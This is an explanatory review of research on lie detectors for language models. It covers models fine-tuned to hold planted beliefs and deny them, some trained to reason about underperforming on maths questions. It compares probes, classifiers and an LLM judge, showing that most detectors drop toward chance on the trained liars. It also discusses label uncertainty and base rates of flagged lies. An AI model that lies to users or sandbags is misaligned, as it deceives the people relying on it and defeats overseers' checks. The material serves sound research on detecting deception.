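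To verify the models' beliefs, the researchers first discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Because they had also trained the models on such reasoning, they then tested whether some of the beliefs affected new tasks. For example, they asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models assumed the trained gender in 60% of such tasks, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

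For comparison, the researchers prompted 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to lie about trivia they knew. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Three of the four did much worse on the trained models. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gets 0.5.

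| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts under honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would count as lies. The first probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but it did little better than guessing at that threshold. The subject of the lies also matters, since the first probe and the classifier again did poorly when the researchers only prompted a model to hide the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so its drop on the trained models more likely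 comes from the fine-tuning than from the kind of lie.

The fourth detector, another language model that reads the chain of thought and the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained models. The verification favours this judge because the researchers kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals the belief in 60 of them. If the judge catches 50 of these and 4 of the other 40, it catches 83% of the lies that pass verification but only 54% of all lies. The verification does not directly favour a probe, which reads the model's activations rather than its written reasoning.

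Changing the method of verification would not remove this problem, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Any test set therefore contains only lies that some method can already detect. The scores on the trained models may also be low because the probes missed real beliefs, or because some of the models did not hold the belief when they denied it.

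### Contradictions that are not lies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such labels are so uncertain. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be more like the opossum. One way to test whether deception is strategic is to vary what the target believes and see whether the deceptive behaviour changes accordingly.

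They also doubt whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone, and point out that a prompt may change what a model believes. The second point is the most relevant to truth probes. If a prompt makes the model believe a falsehood, a probe reading of "true" for that falsehood correctly measures the model's belief, and the label "lie" is wrong. Researchers who label every contradiction between a neutral and a pressured answer as a lie would count this reading as a failure of the probe.

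The definition of lying affects how to interpret scores on Liars' Bench, a benchmark Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Did you lie?*, the benchmark counts a model's statement as a lie if the model believes the contrary in any context, while the UK researchers require it to hold that belief in the context where it lies. *Did you lie?* also reports that probes and classifiers like those in the table scored near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Under the benchmark's looser definition, a low score may partly reflect statements that the model did not believe to be false when it made them.

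In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable lie labels can be. They asked models neutral questions, repeated them under pressure and marked contradictions as possible lies. Another model then reviewed these cases with full information and changed about 25% of the labels. If the revised labels are right, a perfect detector would disagree with about a quarter of the originals. The detectors were language models fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied, not probes. Their AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data but 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

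### How many flagged falsehoods are lies

Even with perfect labels, a probe that catches most lies can be wrong about most of the outputs it flags. Suppose that 10% of a model's false outputs are lies and the rest are honest errors. A probe flags 80% of the lies and 20% of the errors. Out of 1,000 false outputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors | 180 | 720 | 900 |
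| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged outputs, or 31%, are lies. The flag is still informative, since it raises the chance of a lie from 10% to 31%, and its absence lowers the chance to about 3%. In general, the share of flagged outputs that are lies is

rh / [rh + (1 − r)f]

where r is the share of false outputs that are lies, h is the share of lies that the probe flags, and f is the share of errors that it flags. If half of the false outputs were lies, the same probe would be right about 80% of its flags. If 1% were lies, it would be right about 4%.

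When lies are rare, the share of flagged outputs that are lies depends much more on f than on h. With r at 10%, lowering f from 20% to 1% raises that share from 31% to 90%. When the UK researchers replicated an earlier probe and corrected an apparent mistake in how its code set the threshold, the share of lies it caught (h) fell from at least 96% to 73.2%, with false alarms at 1%. If that 1% also applied to errors, the share of flagged outputs that are lies would fall only from 91% to 89%.

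The value of f also depends on whether the probe tracks truth, the model's own belief, or how widely a claim is believed. A perfect truth probe flags every false output, including sincere errors, so only 10% of its flags would be lies. A perfect belief probe flags every lie and no sincere errors. A probe that tracks how widely a claim is believed flags errors about obscure facts but misses lies that repeat a common misconception.

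High accuracy on true and false statements doesn't mean that f is low, because a test scored by truth counts a reading of "false" as correct even when the model believes the false statement. False alarms on ordinary chat replies don't measure f either, since most of those replies may be correct. To estimate f, researchers need false statements that the model sincerely believes. They can use planted claims if they have evidence besides the probe's reading that the model believes them.
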